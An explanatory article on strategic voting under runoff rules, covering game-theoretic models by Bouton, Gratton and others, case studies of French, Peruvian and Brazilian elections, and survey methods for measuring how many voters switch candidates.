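Their first proposition is that three two-candidate equilibria always exist, one for each pair of candidates, whatever voters prefer. For example, suppose W's supporters are 10 per cent of voters and all vote for W, leaving R with 55 per cent and S with 35. A ballot is then most likely to matter by deciding whether R wins outright, so W's supporters who prefer R to S should vote for R. The others want to stop R from winning outright, and a vote for S or W does that equally well. But their ballot is next most likely to matter by giving S an outright win, which only a vote for S can do, so they should vote for S, leaving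 W with no votes.

With more candidates, there is still one such equilibrium for every pair. The race between R, C, M and L would have six, including three in which R gets no votes. The theory therefore allows far more outcomes than anyone would predict, so something outside it, such as polls or party endorsements, must determine which one occurs.

According to the second proposition, there may also be an equilibrium in which all three candidates get votes. Everyone who prefers R to the runner-up votes for R. The rest vote for S or W, and some of W's supporters choose S because S is more likely to beat R.

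### How a Condorcet winner can end up with 19 per cent

In an example from Bouton and Gratton, 35 per cent of voters rank S first, 40 per cent W and 25 per cent R. S would beat R by 65 to 35 and W by 51 to 49, so S is the Condorcet winner. W would also beat R.

| Ranking | Share of voters | First-round vote in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| R, S, W | 16% | R |
| R, W, S | 9% | R |
| S, R, W | 20% | R |
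| S, W, R | 15% | S |
| W, R, S | 10% | W |
| W, S, R | 30% | W (26%) or S (4%) |

The expected result is 45 per cent for R, 36 for W and 19 for S. R is five points short of an outright win and W is second, so a ballot is most likely to matter by deciding whether R wins outright or faces W in a runoff. In a committee of 100 voters, a ballot is several times as likely to decide this as to decide whether W or S finishes second. With 1,000 voters, it is billions of times as likely, so voters consider the race for second place only if they are still indifferent between two ballots after considering whether R wins outright.

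The largest group to switch is the 20 per cent of voters who rank S first, R second and W last. They vote for R because an outright win for R guarantees them their second choice, while a runoff might elect W. S loses more than half of its supporters this way.

S's other supporters rank R last and want a runoff. Voting for S or W helps equally to bring one about, so they consider the next most likely event, the tie for second place, and vote for S.

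The 30 per cent who rank W first and R last also want a runoff, but they have to choose between W, whom they prefer, and S, who is more likely to beat R. They face the same trade-off as the voter who considered skipping M for C. If S would beat R eight times in ten and W would do so six times in ten, a voter who gives W 100 points and R zero should switch to S if they give S more than 75. In the example, voters making up 4 of the 30 percentage points switch. The 10 per cent who rank W first and S last have no reason to switch.

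The runoff is between R and W, and W should win it by 55 to 45. If everyone had voted sincerely, W and S would have reached the runoff with 40 and 35 per cent, and S would have won. Strategic voting has eliminated S, whom a majority prefers to either of the others.

Bouton and Gratton connect this result with the 2007 French presidential election. Most polls indicated that the centrist François Bayrou would beat any opponent in the second round, but he finished behind Nicolas Sarkozy on the right and Ségolène Royal on the left in the first. In the model, strategic voting can eliminate a centrist, but it may not have caused Bayrou's defeat. A centrist can also lose when everyone votes sincerely, if many voters rank the centrist second and too few rank the centrist first.

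### Why Niou reached a more favourable conclusion

*Strategic Voting under Plurality and Runoff Rules* (Niou, 2001) finds that electing the Condorcet winner requires strategic voting less often under a runoff than under plurality. With the same numbers, sincere voting under plurality would elect W with 40 per cent, and S could win only if some of R's supporters switched, whereas S wins under a runoff without any switching.

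Niou also concluded that, under a runoff, strategic voting ensures the Condorcet winner's victory. In Bouton and Gratton's example it has the opposite effect, because every voter decides alone. If the 20 per cent who left S for R all went back and nobody else changed their vote, S would have 39 per cent, W 36 and R 25. S would then beat W in the runoff, giving these voters their favourite, but none of them has a reason to go back alone.

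Bouton and Gratton note that earlier work allowing groups of voters to agree to change their votes together found that whenever a Condorcet winner existed, it was the only stable outcome. How well a runoff serves a majority therefore depends a good deal on whether parties, polls or endorsements can get supporters to coordinate their votes.

### Why all-sincere and pushover equilibria drop out

Bouton and Gratton's third proposition is that no other equilibrium passes their test. This rules out two patterns earlier writers had expected: sincere voting by everybody and pushover voting.

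The proof depends on whether the most likely pivotal event is an outright win by the front-runner or a tie for second place. If it is the tie, a ballot for the front-runner does nothing to break it, so every strategic voter votes for one of the two challengers. The front-runner then has no votes and cannot be the front-runner. Sincere voting in the example would run into this problem. W would lead with 40 per cent, S and R would compete for second place with 35 and 25, and strategic voters would all abandon W to choose W's opponent in the runoff.

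So in any equilibrium that passes the test, the most likely event must be an outright win by the front-runner. The third candidate's supporters who prefer the front-runner to the runner-up then switch to the front-runner, as S's supporters did. The model includes voters with every ranking, so there are always some who switch, and it is impossible for everyone to vote sincerely. Bouton's earlier model allowed everyone to vote sincerely only because R's supporters had nothing to gain from choosing between M and L as opponents, so they stayed with R even when the tie for second place was the most likely event.

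Pushover voting fails for a similar reason. If an outright win is the most likely event, R's supporters want to vote for R. If a tie for second place is more likely, they all want to vote for a challenger, and R stops being the front-runner. The two events must be equally likely for only some of them to desert R. Bouton and Gratton give an example with 47.549 per cent for R, 28 for W and 24.451 for S. Any drop in S's share would send many of the pushover votes back to R. Voters might know each other's intentions that precisely in a small committee, but they could not in a national electorate.

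In this theory, the temptation to cast a pushover vote is part of why sincere voting by everyone is unstable, even though it leads to no lasting pattern of pushover votes.

### When most voters are not strategic

In the model's three-candidate equilibrium, everyone who prefers R to the runner-up already votes for R in the first round, so R has no votes to gain in the second and should lose any runoff against the runner-up. This prediction is plainly wrong. Bouton and Gratton cite American evidence that the first-round leader wins about 70 per cent of the time. They attribute the error to the assumptions that everyone is strategic and that the chances in the runoff are fixed.

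They then suppose that 70 per cent of voters, whatever their preferences, always vote for their favourites. In one example R gets 44.3 per cent in the first round, W 43 and S 12.7, and R wins the runoff with 52 per cent. R's extra 7.7 points come from S supporters who prefer R to W but voted for S in the first round. In principle, researchers could use such gains to estimate how many voters are strategic.

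Pushover votes also become possible because loyal supporters keep R in front, which frees strategic voters to choose R's opponent in the runoff. In Bouton and Gratton's example, 11 per cent of voters are strategic (the article prints 0.11 per cent, but the arithmetic uses 11). Their preferences are as follows.

| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| R, S, W | 13% |
| R, W, S | 28% |
| S, R, W | 14.5% |
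| S, W, R | 15.5% |
| W, S, R | 23% |
| W, R, S | 6% |

Sincere voting would give R 41 per cent, S 30 and W 29. R would face S in the runoff and lose by 47 to 53. But the most likely pivotal event is a tie between S and W, so R's strategic supporters leave R. In Bouton and Gratton's calculation, they vote for whichever of W and S they rank second. This gives R 36.5 per cent, W 32.1 and S 31.4. R now faces W and should win by 55.5 to 44.5. If all of R's strategic supporters voted for W, W's lead over S would be even larger.

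A front-runner needs more than a third of the vote, and in a pushover equilibrium all of it must come from loyal supporters. If a third of voters were strategic, the other two-thirds would supply that many votes only if more than half of the electorate ranked R first. A candidate that popular would hardly need pushover votes, so in this model they are a concern only when fewer than a third of voters are strategic.

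Bouton and Gratton quote estimates of this share from other research, ranging from a lower bound of about 10 per cent to 85 per cent. Theory alone cannot rule out pushover voting across that whole range, although the surveys they cite on pushover voting in France found none.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models have only three candidates. Bouton argues that this is mostly harmless, because supporters of a candidate in clear fourth place would abandon that candidate anyway. But the models therefore start after much of the difficult coordination is over. They do not explain how the left settles on M rather than L, or which three of thirteen candidates become viable. Bouton acknowledges that this selection may go badly and leaves it for later research.

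The assumption of shared expectations is more doubtful. Voters in these models know how preferences are distributed and are unsure only about who will turn out, which is why one event can be billions of times as likely as another. If the example with S on 19 per cent allowed for polling errors of the size discussed earlier, one vote would be perhaps fifteen to twenty times as likely to decide whether R wins outright as to decide who comes second. Most S supporters who prefer R to W would still switch, but not those who think R is nearly as bad as W. Voters who read different polls, or trust their own side's chances too much, might not even agree on who is second.

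Uncertainty about the runoff matters most to the two-candidate equilibria. Bouton and Gratton assume a fixed chance of an upset, which allows for voters changing their minds between rounds. This seems more realistic than relying on random turnout alone. They also find that if the chance of an upset shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, at least two of the three equilibria remain, but the one in which W is the only challenger can disappear if W has too little support against R.

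A different source of uncertainty leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Miscounts, Duverger's Law and Duverger's Hypothesis*, Messner and Polborn (2011) assume that voters know one another's preferences but that each ballot has the same small chance of going uncounted. They consider only equilibria that survive whenever this chance is small enough. In all of these equilibria, exactly two candidates get votes under plurality, while more than two almost always do in the first round of a runoff election.

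The Condorcet winner also does better in Messner and Polborn's results than in Bouton's. In many races, only one candidate can win in an equilibrium of this kind. If majority preferences are also consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, that candidate is the Condorcet winner. Voters in their model have little reason to fear an upset in the runoff, because reversing a known majority would take an unlikely number of lost ballots. In Bouton's model, voters fear an upset because the electorate or its opinions may change. That possibility seems more important than lost ballots in a national election with two weeks or more of campaigning between the rounds, but the disagreement shows how much the two-candidate result depends on it.

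### Voting as a member of a group

All the calculations so far depend on the chance that a single ballot is decisive. In a large electorate that chance is tiny, so people who voted only to affect the result would not find even a short walk to the polling station worthwhile. Since millions do vote, critics can reasonably doubt that voters choose a candidate by comparing pivotal events.

One response is that people think about what their group should do. Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, assume that voters ask which rule would be best for people with the same preferences if all of them followed it, and that voters get enough satisfaction from doing their part to follow that rule. The group's decision matters even though no single ballot does, because the group can easily change the result. Bouton and Ogden also make each group's turnout uncertain, anywhere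 from nobody to everybody, so the group cannot be sure who will win.

If L's supporters move to M as a group, they give up L's chance of winning but reduce R's. Suppose that with sincere voting L would win 15 per cent of the time, M 45 and R 40, and that with L's supporters behind M, R would win only 35 per cent of the time. If they score L at 100, M at 80 and R at zero, they lose 0.15 × 20 = 3 points by giving up L's chance and gain 0.05 × 80 = 4 by reducing R's, so they should move. If they score M at 60 instead, they lose 6 points and gain 3, so they should stay with L.

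Strength of preference therefore matters in an electorate of any size, whereas it does not matter in the two-candidate equilibria of the one-vote models. The group model also makes more definite predictions. In the one-vote models, voters may vote for almost any candidate because they expect others to. In Bouton and Ogden's model, sincere voting and two-candidate voting are never both equilibria of the same race. Sincere voting is more likely to be the equilibrium when R is weak and when M and L divide the majority evenly. Two different two-candidate equilibria can exist only if R is a serious threat, the majority is fairly evenly split, and its members care more about stopping R than about choosing between M and L.

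The model also supports part of Duverger's expectation. Whenever sincere voting is an equilibrium under plurality, it is also one in the first round of a runoff election, and in some races it is an equilibrium only under the runoff. The second round gives the majority another chance to unite against R, so splitting its vote in the first round is less risky. French legislative elections fall between plurality and runoff elections. Because a third candidate can qualify for the second round there, M and L might both advance and split the majority's vote again, so their supporters have more reason to unite in the first round.

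Some evidence goes against this part of the theory. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Gallego and colleagues observed similar levels of coordination under both rules, even when sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff.

The group model also assumes that a group exists and can find its rule. Bouton and Ogden treat all of a candidate's supporters as a single player if they share the same preferences. L's real supporters have different opinions of M, may not know how many others agree with them, and have nobody with the authority to announce the rule. A party leader who withdraws and endorses M can give them a rule, but without such a signal, each supporter has to guess what the others will regard as their duty, which is not much easier than guessing how they will vote.

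## How switching goes wrong in real elections

Voters have to guess what others will do from polls that are a few days old and sometimes wrong. In four elections since 2002, the third-placed candidate would have reached the runoff if a fairly small part of the electorate had switched.

| Election | Second place | Third place | Gap in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France 2002 | Jean-Marie Le Pen, 16.86% | Lionel Jospin, 16.18% | 194,600 |
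| Peru 2006 | Alan García, 24.32% | Lourdes Flores, 23.81% | 62,578 |
| France 2007 | Ségolène Royal, 25.87% | François Bayrou, 18.57% | 2,679,993 |
| France 2022 | Marine Le Pen, 23.15% | Jean-Luc Mélenchon, 21.95% | 421,308 |

These are official shares of the valid vote. A voter who switches from a minor candidate to the third-place candidate narrows the gap with second place by one vote. Switching from the second-place candidate narrows it by two, so half as many voters would need to switch.

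### France 2002: a runoff that seemed settled

In April 2002 nearly everyone in France expected a runoff between the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, and the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin. The last polls had Chirac at about 20 per cent, Jospin at about 18 and Jean-Marie Le Pen, of the far-right National Front, at about 14. Le Pen came second in the first round, eliminating Jospin, and lost the runoff to Chirac by 82 per cent to 18.

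Sixteen candidates stood in the first round of France's 2002 presidential election. Four of them (Jean-Pierre Chevènement, Noël Mamère, Robert Hue and Christiane Taubira) came from parties that had joined Lionel Jospin's governing coalition in 1997. Together they took 4.64 million votes, slightly more than Jospin's 4.61 million. Jospin would have reached the runoff if 194,601 of their voters, about one in 24, had switched to him. Three in ten of Taubira's voters would have been enough.

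If these voters made a mistake, it was being so sure that Jospin would qualify. With polling errors as large as those in the earlier invented race, a candidate polling at 14 per cent has about a one in five chance of beating one polling at 18. Le Pen had also been rising in the polls while Jospin fell. Jospin's chances shrank further as more people withheld their votes from him because they thought his place was safe.

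The number of people who reasoned this way can be estimated from surveys but not from the vote count. Some may have been angry with Jospin for saying that his programme was not socialist, and might have stayed at home rather than vote for him. Chevènement also attracted voters from the right, who had no reason to help Jospin. Jospin might still have lost a runoff against Chirac, since polls had them roughly level. For a left-wing voter, though, an even chance of winning was far better than a choice between Chirac and Le Pen.

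### Peru 2006 and France 2007: the strongest runoff candidate comes third

In Peru's 2006 election, polls favoured the conservative Lourdes Flores in a runoff against either of her main rivals, Ollanta Humala, a nationalist former army officer, and Alan García, a former president. The last polls published before the first round had her in second place, a few points ahead of García, but she finished half a point behind him and missed the runoff.

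Flores needed 62,579 more votes to reach the second round. About 7 per cent of the 912,420 people who voted for Martha Chávez, from the movement of the former president Alberto Fujimori, could have supplied them by switching to Flores. So could fewer than one in eleven of the voters who backed Valentín Paniagua, a centrist. It would also have been enough for 31,290 of García's own voters, about one in a hundred, to switch to Flores.

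García beat Humala by 52.6 per cent to 47.4, so his voters had no cause for regret, and anyone whose main aim was to stop Humala also got what they wanted. Voters who preferred Flores to García lost out, including any supporters of Chávez or Paniagua who had thought she was safe. Even their loss is uncertain, because García had attacked Flores as the candidate of the rich, and Humala would have had eight weeks to do the same before the second round.

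In France the following year, the centrist François Bayrou had the same advantage in runoff polls but was much further from qualifying. The Socialist Ségolène Royal trailed the conservative Nicolas Sarkozy in those polls. Sarkozy led the first round with 31.18 per cent, and Royal finished second, more than seven points ahead of Bayrou. Sarkozy then won the runoff with 53 per cent.

To overtake Royal, Bayrou would have needed about 1.34 million of her voters, or one in seven. Without them, he would have needed 2.68 million voters from elsewhere, equal to more than two-thirds of the number who voted for the six minor left-wing candidates. So the switchers would have had to be mostly people whose favourite could still reach the second round. A Royal supporter who found Bayrou tolerable and badly wanted to beat Sarkozy had a good reason to switch, but only if more than a million others did the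 same.

A partial switch would have carried little risk. Royal and Bayrou had 44 per cent between them, so even an equal split would have left both well ahead of Jean-Marie Le Pen, who had 10 per cent. But these voters had no signal to switch, and the memory of 2002 discouraged them from doing so. The Socialists urged the left to unite behind Royal in the first round so that it would not miss the runoff again. The combined share of the other left-wing candidates fell from 26.7 per cent in 2002 to 10.6 per cent. Tactical voting explains only part of that fall, because Chevènement and Taubira backed Royal instead of standing. The left still coordinated better than in 2002, but behind the candidate with the poorer chance of beating Sarkozy.

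The polls make it reasonable to guess that Bayrou would have won, but this is uncertain because Sarkozy had spent months campaigning against Royal and had not yet had to campaign against Bayrou alone.

### France 2022: a late move that fell just short

Jean-Luc Mélenchon, of the radical left, polled around 10 per cent in January 2022. The last polls before the first round of the French presidential election in April put him at 17 or 18 per cent, about six points behind Marine Le Pen. He finished with 21.95 per cent, only 1.2 points behind her, while Emmanuel Macron came first with 27.85 per cent.

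In the first round of France's 2022 presidential election, Yannick Jadot of the Greens, Fabien Roussel of the Communists and Anne Hidalgo of the Socialists won 3.05 million votes between them. If 421,309 of their voters, fewer than one in seven, had switched to Jean-Luc Mélenchon, he would have faced Emmanuel Macron in the runoff. Slightly more than half of Roussel's voters would have been enough. Mélenchon had also missed the runoff in 2017, when he finished 618,540 votes short of second place and the Socialist Benoît Hamon took 2.29 million.

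Late switching of this kind is hard to complete. The final polls miss people who change their minds after being interviewed, so the gap looks wider than it is just when the remaining supporters of smaller candidates are deciding whether to switch. Those who have not switched by then also tend to be the hardest to persuade. Many of Jadot's voters disagreed with Mélenchon about Europe and Russia, and many of Roussel's did about nuclear power.

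The extra votes would probably have changed the runoff pair without changing the president, because Macron beat Mélenchon by more than he beat Le Pen in polls about hypothetical runoffs. A voter who wanted Le Pen out of the second round might still have found the switch worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that nobody else reacts. Some of the 2.49 million people who voted for Éric Zemmour, Le Pen's far-right rival, might also have switched to her if they had seen Mélenchon about to overtake her.

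### Brazil 2026: voting to end the contest early

Brazilians, like the French, call a strategic vote a "useful vote". In their October 2026 election, there was little doubt about who would reach the runoff. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, were far ahead of everyone else. Switching from a minor candidate to either of them could matter only by helping that candidate win outright in the first round.

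By 21 September, Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign was courting his rivals' voters to try to win in the first round (Oliveira 2026, *Flávio acelera voto útil para tentar ganhar no 1º turno*). A week later, both his campaign and Lula's were asking for strategic votes, while candidates of the centre and right tried to hold on to their supporters. Specialists were divided about the effect (Rocha 2026, *Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro disputam voto útil na reta final da eleição*).

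The logic of the appeal to right-wing voters was odd at the time. In a poll published on 24 September, Lula led Flávio Bolsonaro by 41 per cent to 37. Guilherme Russo, a director of the polling firm Quaest, said in *Voto útil ganha força na reta final entre Lula e Flávio* (Dias, 2026) that movement among the candidates behind Lula does not change the chance of a runoff. He is right that such movement cannot stop Lula from winning in the first round, but he overlooks the possibility that Bolsonaro might pass half of the vote, which must have seemed remote when he was on 37 per cent.

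On 4 October, Bolsonaro took 47.03 per cent of the valid vote and Lula 45.16. According to *Lula x Flávio no 2º turno* (Carrança, 2026), it was the closest first round since Brazil's return to democracy. Augusto Cury had 2.89 per cent, Renan Santos 2.24 and Ronaldo Caiado 2.18. Bolsonaro was 2.97 points, or about 3.5 million votes, short of an outright win.

There may have been just enough votes available for Bolsonaro to win in the first round. In an Ipespe poll taken before the runoff, 59 per cent of Caiado's voters, 50 per cent of Cury's and 40 per cent of Santos's chose him over Lula (Silva, 2026, *Ipespe Poll Has Caiado Voters 59% for Flávio*). If all of those who chose him had voted for him in the first round, he would have had 50.7 per cent. Quaest found that only 30 per cent of Cury's voters chose Bolsonaro, while 34 per cent chose Lula (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Quaest*). Using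 Quaest's 30 per cent for Cury's voters lowers Bolsonaro's total to 50.1 per cent.

So to win outright, Bolsonaro would have needed between four-fifths and nearly all of the minor candidates' voters who leaned towards him to switch. This estimate is rough, because a candidate with 2 or 3 per cent of the vote has only a few dozen supporters in a typical national poll. If Ipespe's three percentages were each ten points too high, Bolsonaro would have fallen short of half the vote even if all of these voters had switched.

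Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.79 per cent, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Com 100% das seções totalizadas, Lula teve 51,79% e Flávio, 48,21%* (2026). No first-round leader had lost a Brazilian presidential runoff before. For a Caiado supporter who preferred Bolsonaro to Lula, the first round had been the better chance to elect Bolsonaro. Bouton's model describes this risk, including the change in the electorate. Turnout rose from 78.9 to 80.8 per cent between the rounds. Lula gained more than ten million votes, but the minor candidates had received only 9.3 million, so some of his new votes must have come from people who had voted for Bolsonaro or had not cast a valid vote in the first round.

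Three days before the first round, Gomes (2026), in *Pesquisa*, reported that 53 per cent of Caiado's supporters and 55 per cent of Romeu Zema's might change candidate if they thought theirs could not win. But the question was hypothetical, and people who say they might switch often don't. Comparing the last polls with the result, using figures collected by Souza (2026) in *Institutos erram feio em pesquisas para presidente, governos e Senado*, comes closer to showing whether right-wing voters responded to the appeal.

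| | Lula | Flávio Bolsonaro | All other answers or votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datafolha | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Quaest | 46% | 45% | 9% |
| Real Time Big Data | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| AtlasIntel | 47% | 44.1% | 8.9% |
| CNT | 47.8% | 42.1% | 10.1% |
| Official count | 45.2% | 47.0% | 7.8% |

The last column may include undecided and blank answers as well as minor candidates, so the polls are not strictly comparable with the count or with one another. Datafolha's figures fit a late move by right-wing voters well, because Lula's share hardly changed and Bolsonaro gained the five points that everyone else lost. The CNT and AtlasIntel figures fit less well, because Lula did about two points worse in the count than in either poll, which switching from Caiado or Cury to Bolsonaro cannot explain.

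Pollsters pointed to strong strategic voting on the right, though firms whose polls were wrong have an interest in that explanation. Specialists quoted in Jornal de Brasília's *Abstenção e voto útil explicam Flávio Bolsonaro na frente de Lula* (2026) said abstention also contributed. Overall turnout was almost the same as in 2022, so abstention helps to explain the result only if Lula's supporters were more likely to stay at home. His large gain in the runoff, when turnout rose, is consistent with that. Polling institutes told Pires (2026), in *Por que a maior parte das pesquisas eleitorais não previu Flávio Bolsonaro*, that late decisions alone did not account for the gap between the polls and the result. Some right-wing voters probably switched, but these figures cannot show whether several hundred thousand or several million did.

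### France 2027: a choice that depends on the voter

France holds the first round of its presidential election on 18 April 2027 and the runoff on 2 May. In August 2026, Philippe and Mélenchon were competing to face Marine Le Pen in the runoff, and polls of hypothetical runoffs showed Philippe much closer to her in vote share than Mélenchon was. Glucksmann trailed both men, so his supporters faced a difficult choice about whether to switch to one of them.

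Suppose Philippe had a 45 per cent chance of beating Le Pen and Mélenchon had a 15 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but Philippe does have the better chance. Two Glucksmann supporters both give Le Pen zero points. The first is a moderate who gives Philippe 50 and Mélenchon 40. A runoff between Philippe and Le Pen is worth 22.5 points to this voter (45 per cent of 50), and one between Mélenchon and Le Pen is worth only 6 (15 per cent of 40), so Philippe is clearly the better choice. The second dislikes Philippe's economic policies almost as much as Le Pen's programme and gives Philippe 20 and Mélenchon 70. The same runoffs are worth 9 and 10.5 points to this voter, so Mélenchon is slightly better.

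Both voters are being reasonable. With these chances, Mélenchon is worth helping only if the voter thinks he would improve on Le Pen at least three times as much as Philippe would. Few moderates will think so, but someone who regards Philippe as barely better than Le Pen might. A voter may also help Mélenchon because they believe two weeks of campaigning would improve his chances, or because they want the left on the final ballot.

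By early December the race had changed. RTL's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026) reports that an Ifop poll published on 18 November put Mélenchon four to eight points ahead of Philippe in every line-up that included Philippe. By 3 December, Sondagio's average did not clearly show whether Philippe or Glucksmann was better placed to overtake Mélenchon.

David Lisnard, of the liberal right, also complicated the choice. In a Toluna Harris Interactive poll published on 6 December, he was level with Mélenchon in one first-round line-up and level with Le Pen in a runoff (RTL, 2026). A Glucksmann supporter whose only aim is to stop Le Pen might have to consider a candidate well to the right of their own views. A supporter who gives Lisnard 15 points and Mélenchon 70 would still do better voting for Mélenchon, even if Lisnard has a 50 per cent chance of beating Le Pen and Mélenchon only 15 per cent.

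The results of these polls also depend on which candidates are included. The Toluna Harris poll interviewed 2,435 people on 2 and 3 December and tested six line-ups. Ifop tested seven at the end of November, and Mélenchon had 17 per cent in a broad line-up (PresiTracker2027's *Sondage Ifop pour LCI, Le Figaro, Sud Radio du 30 novembre 2026*). PresiTracker2027's *Sondages de la présidentielle 2027*, a catalogue of 72 polls, does not average them because the lists of candidates differ.

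François Ruffin and Karim Bouamrane had already withdrawn on the left. Withdrawals can prevent vote splitting that voters cannot prevent alone, since nobody can vote for a candidate who is not on the ballot. RTL's *C'est l'intention de vote qui fait le casting* (2026) described polls as replacing the parties' choice between candidates, but the pollsters themselves warned that their figures were fragile so far ahead of the vote.

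A Glucksmann supporter can wait to see whether Glucksmann gets well ahead of Philippe. Candidates have less time, because they can withdraw in favour of another candidate only before the ballot is final.

### Spotting the errors in advance

A candidate can be in the top two in every poll and still miss the runoff. Given typical polling errors in the last week, a second-placed candidate in the high teens needs to lead the third by about nine points to be reasonably safe. Jospin's lead in 2002 was four points and shrinking, and Flores's in 2006 was even smaller. The danger is greater when the combined support of politically close minor candidates exceeds the second-placed candidate's lead. Jospin's four coalition partners together had about four times his lead. A campaign in that position should worry when its allies' supporters call the first round a formality.

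Polls about hypothetical runoffs can show that the strongest candidate is in danger of coming third, but only if pollsters include the third-placed candidate, as they did with Bayrou. The share of the runner-up's supporters who would have to switch to that candidate is roughly half the gap between second and third place, divided by the runner-up's support. An ordinary campaign can persuade one in a hundred of them to switch. Persuading one in seven probably takes an endorsement or a withdrawal, and without either, a voter should not count on others to switch.

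When a candidate is quickly winning over allies' voters, the last published polling gap is probably out of date. Mélenchon finished about four points above his final polls in 2022. Voters waiting for proof that such a candidate can qualify may not get it until election night. The gap also depends on whether the candidate ahead can still draw voters from allies, as Le Pen could.

Whether a front-runner can win outright depends on their share of the valid vote plus the share from minor candidates' voters who would choose them in a runoff. Undecided and blank answers must be excluded first, because including them makes the front-runner look further from half of the vote than they are. If the total is well below 50 per cent, an appeal to finish the contest in the first round is mostly a show of strength. If it is close to 50, as Bolsonaro's was, supporters of minor candidates should decide before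 the first round how much they would mind not having a second.

All of these signs produce false alarms. In the final polls of 2007, Royal also led Bayrou by less than nine points, but she qualified comfortably.

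## Measuring switching with voter surveys

Official first-round results don't show which candidates voters preferred, so researchers have to ask voters to find out how many voted for someone other than their favourite. They usually ask voters how much they like each candidate, whom they voted for, and what chance they thought each candidate had. Among voters whose favourite was not viable, they then count those who voted for the viable candidate they liked best.

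Blais and Degan (2017), in *L'étude empirique du vote stratégique*, call this the direct approach. Studies using it have always found some strategic voting, though often not much. The indirect approach uses similar answers in a statistical model to estimate whether voters' expectations affected their choice beyond what their preferences explain.

### Finding the switchers

In the week before the 2007 French legislative elections, the polling firm OpinionWay asked voters all the questions needed to measure switching. Respondents rated the candidates in their own district from 0 to 10 and named the one they were most likely to vote for. Those who expected a runoff also scored candidates' chances of reaching it, from 0 for no chance to 10 for certain, and then their chances of winning it. With both estimates of a candidate's chances, a researcher can distinguish voters whose favourite is too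 weak to reach the runoff from those whose favourite is too weak to win it.

Even with good questions, it can be hard to tell who a voter's favourite is. Some respondents rated only the candidates they disliked and gave them all very low marks. A candidate rated 1 out of 10 is unlikely to be a voter's favourite, so the researchers required a favourite to have a mark of at least 5. This and similar exclusions reduced the sample from 5,920 people to 3,825.

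The researcher must also decide which candidates were viable. In a survey of 1,000 people in the invented race, about 340 would have R as their favourite, 240 C, 230 M, 120 L and 70 minor candidates. Suppose 30 of L's supporters and 10 supporters of minor candidates vote for M, whom they all prefer to R and C, and everyone else votes sincerely. If R, C and M count as viable, 190 people have a favourite who is not viable, and 40 of them have switched.

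Studies of plurality elections usually count only the top two candidates as viable. Under that rule, M's 230 supporters would also seem to have a reason to leave their favourite, and the number of voters with such a reason would rise from 190 to 420. None of the 40 actual switchers would count, because M would no longer be viable. Counting three candidates as viable works better for a runoff election, but it is still a rule of thumb. In France's 2017 presidential election, for example, the top four candidates finished within five points of one another.

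The direct approach also misses some voters who calculate carefully. The supporter of L who gave M 60 points was best off voting for C, because C had a better chance of beating R. A researcher would not count that vote as strategic, since C is not the viable candidate this voter likes best. But the researcher would count a vote for M as strategic even if M were already certain to reach the runoff and the vote could achieve nothing.

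### All voters, or only those with a reason to switch

The 40 switchers in the invented survey are 4 per cent of all respondents but 21 per cent of those whose favourite was not viable. Blais and Degan give real figures from one British and four Canadian plurality elections. Between 10 and 15 per cent of voters thought their favourite party was not one of the two main contenders in their district. Between 3 and 5 per cent of all voters had such a favourite and voted instead for the main contender they preferred, which is about a third of those whose favourite was not a main contender.

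The share of all voters who switched is more useful for judging whether switching changed a result, because even a third of a very small group may be too few to move anyone into the runoff. The share among those with a reason to switch is more useful for understanding how people decide, because supporters of viable candidates mostly had no reason to switch. But it still isn't the share of voters who are strategic. Someone who knows that L will lose may stay with L because they like M and C equally, or because they want L to finish with a respectable score.

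The choice matters particularly when comparing voting rules. In the invented race, 42 per cent of voters have a favourite outside the top two, but only 19 per cent have one outside the top three. If a third of those with a reason to switch did so under each rule, switchers would make up 14 per cent of the electorate under plurality and about 6 per cent under a runoff. A researcher who divided by all voters might conclude that a runoff makes people less strategic, even though voters with a reason to switch were equally likely to do so under both rules.

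Voters' beliefs about the race also affect the denominator. Suppose 40 of L's 120 supporters wrongly believe that L can reach the runoff, and vote for L. A researcher who judges viability by the official result counts them as people who had a reason to switch and did not, which gives a switching rate of 21 per cent. A researcher who goes by each voter's own beliefs leaves them out, and the rate rises to 27 per cent. Voters' own beliefs are the better guide to their reasoning, but only if they rate the candidates' chances honestly rather than just giving high scores to candidates they like.

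The rate is also less precise when the group is small. In a random sample of 1,450 people, a rate of 4 per cent has a margin of error of about one point. If only an eighth of the sample has a reason to switch, a rate of one-third within that group has a margin of error of about seven points.

### Modelling the choice instead

The indirect approach avoids a sharp line between viable and hopeless candidates. In a simple version, the researcher gives every candidate a score for each voter:

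score = a × liking + b × perceived chance of reaching the runoff

The predicted probability that a voter chooses a candidate is e raised to the power of that candidate's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the candidates. The researcher estimates a and b from the survey answers. If b is zero, perceived chances make no difference once liking is held fixed. If b is positive, a voter who likes two candidates equally is more likely to choose the one they think has the better chance.

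Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.3. The table applies these invented values to a supporter of L.

| Candidate | Liking (0–10) | Perceived chance (0–10) | Predicted vote if b = 0 | Predicted vote if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 9 | 1 | 81.9% | 57.4% |
| M | 7 | 5 | 16.5% | 38.5% |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| R | 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Taking the candidates' chances into account lowers this voter's probability of choosing L by about 25 percentage points, and most of that probability shifts to M. A researcher can repeat the calculation for everyone in the sample to estimate how many people would have voted differently if they had ignored the candidates' chances. Blais and Degan describe this kind of simulation as one of the main uses of the indirect approach.

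In this simple model, even a candidate the voter rates at zero, like R, gains a little from being the likely winner. That would be a bandwagon effect, not strategic voting. A model closer to the theory would let a candidate's chances matter more when the voter has more to gain from that candidate's victory. *Strategic Vote Choice in One-round and Two-round Elections* tests a model based on both benefit and perceived viability, using laboratory elections instead of a survey. The same model fitted both voting systems, though viability had a slightly weaker effect in two-round elections.

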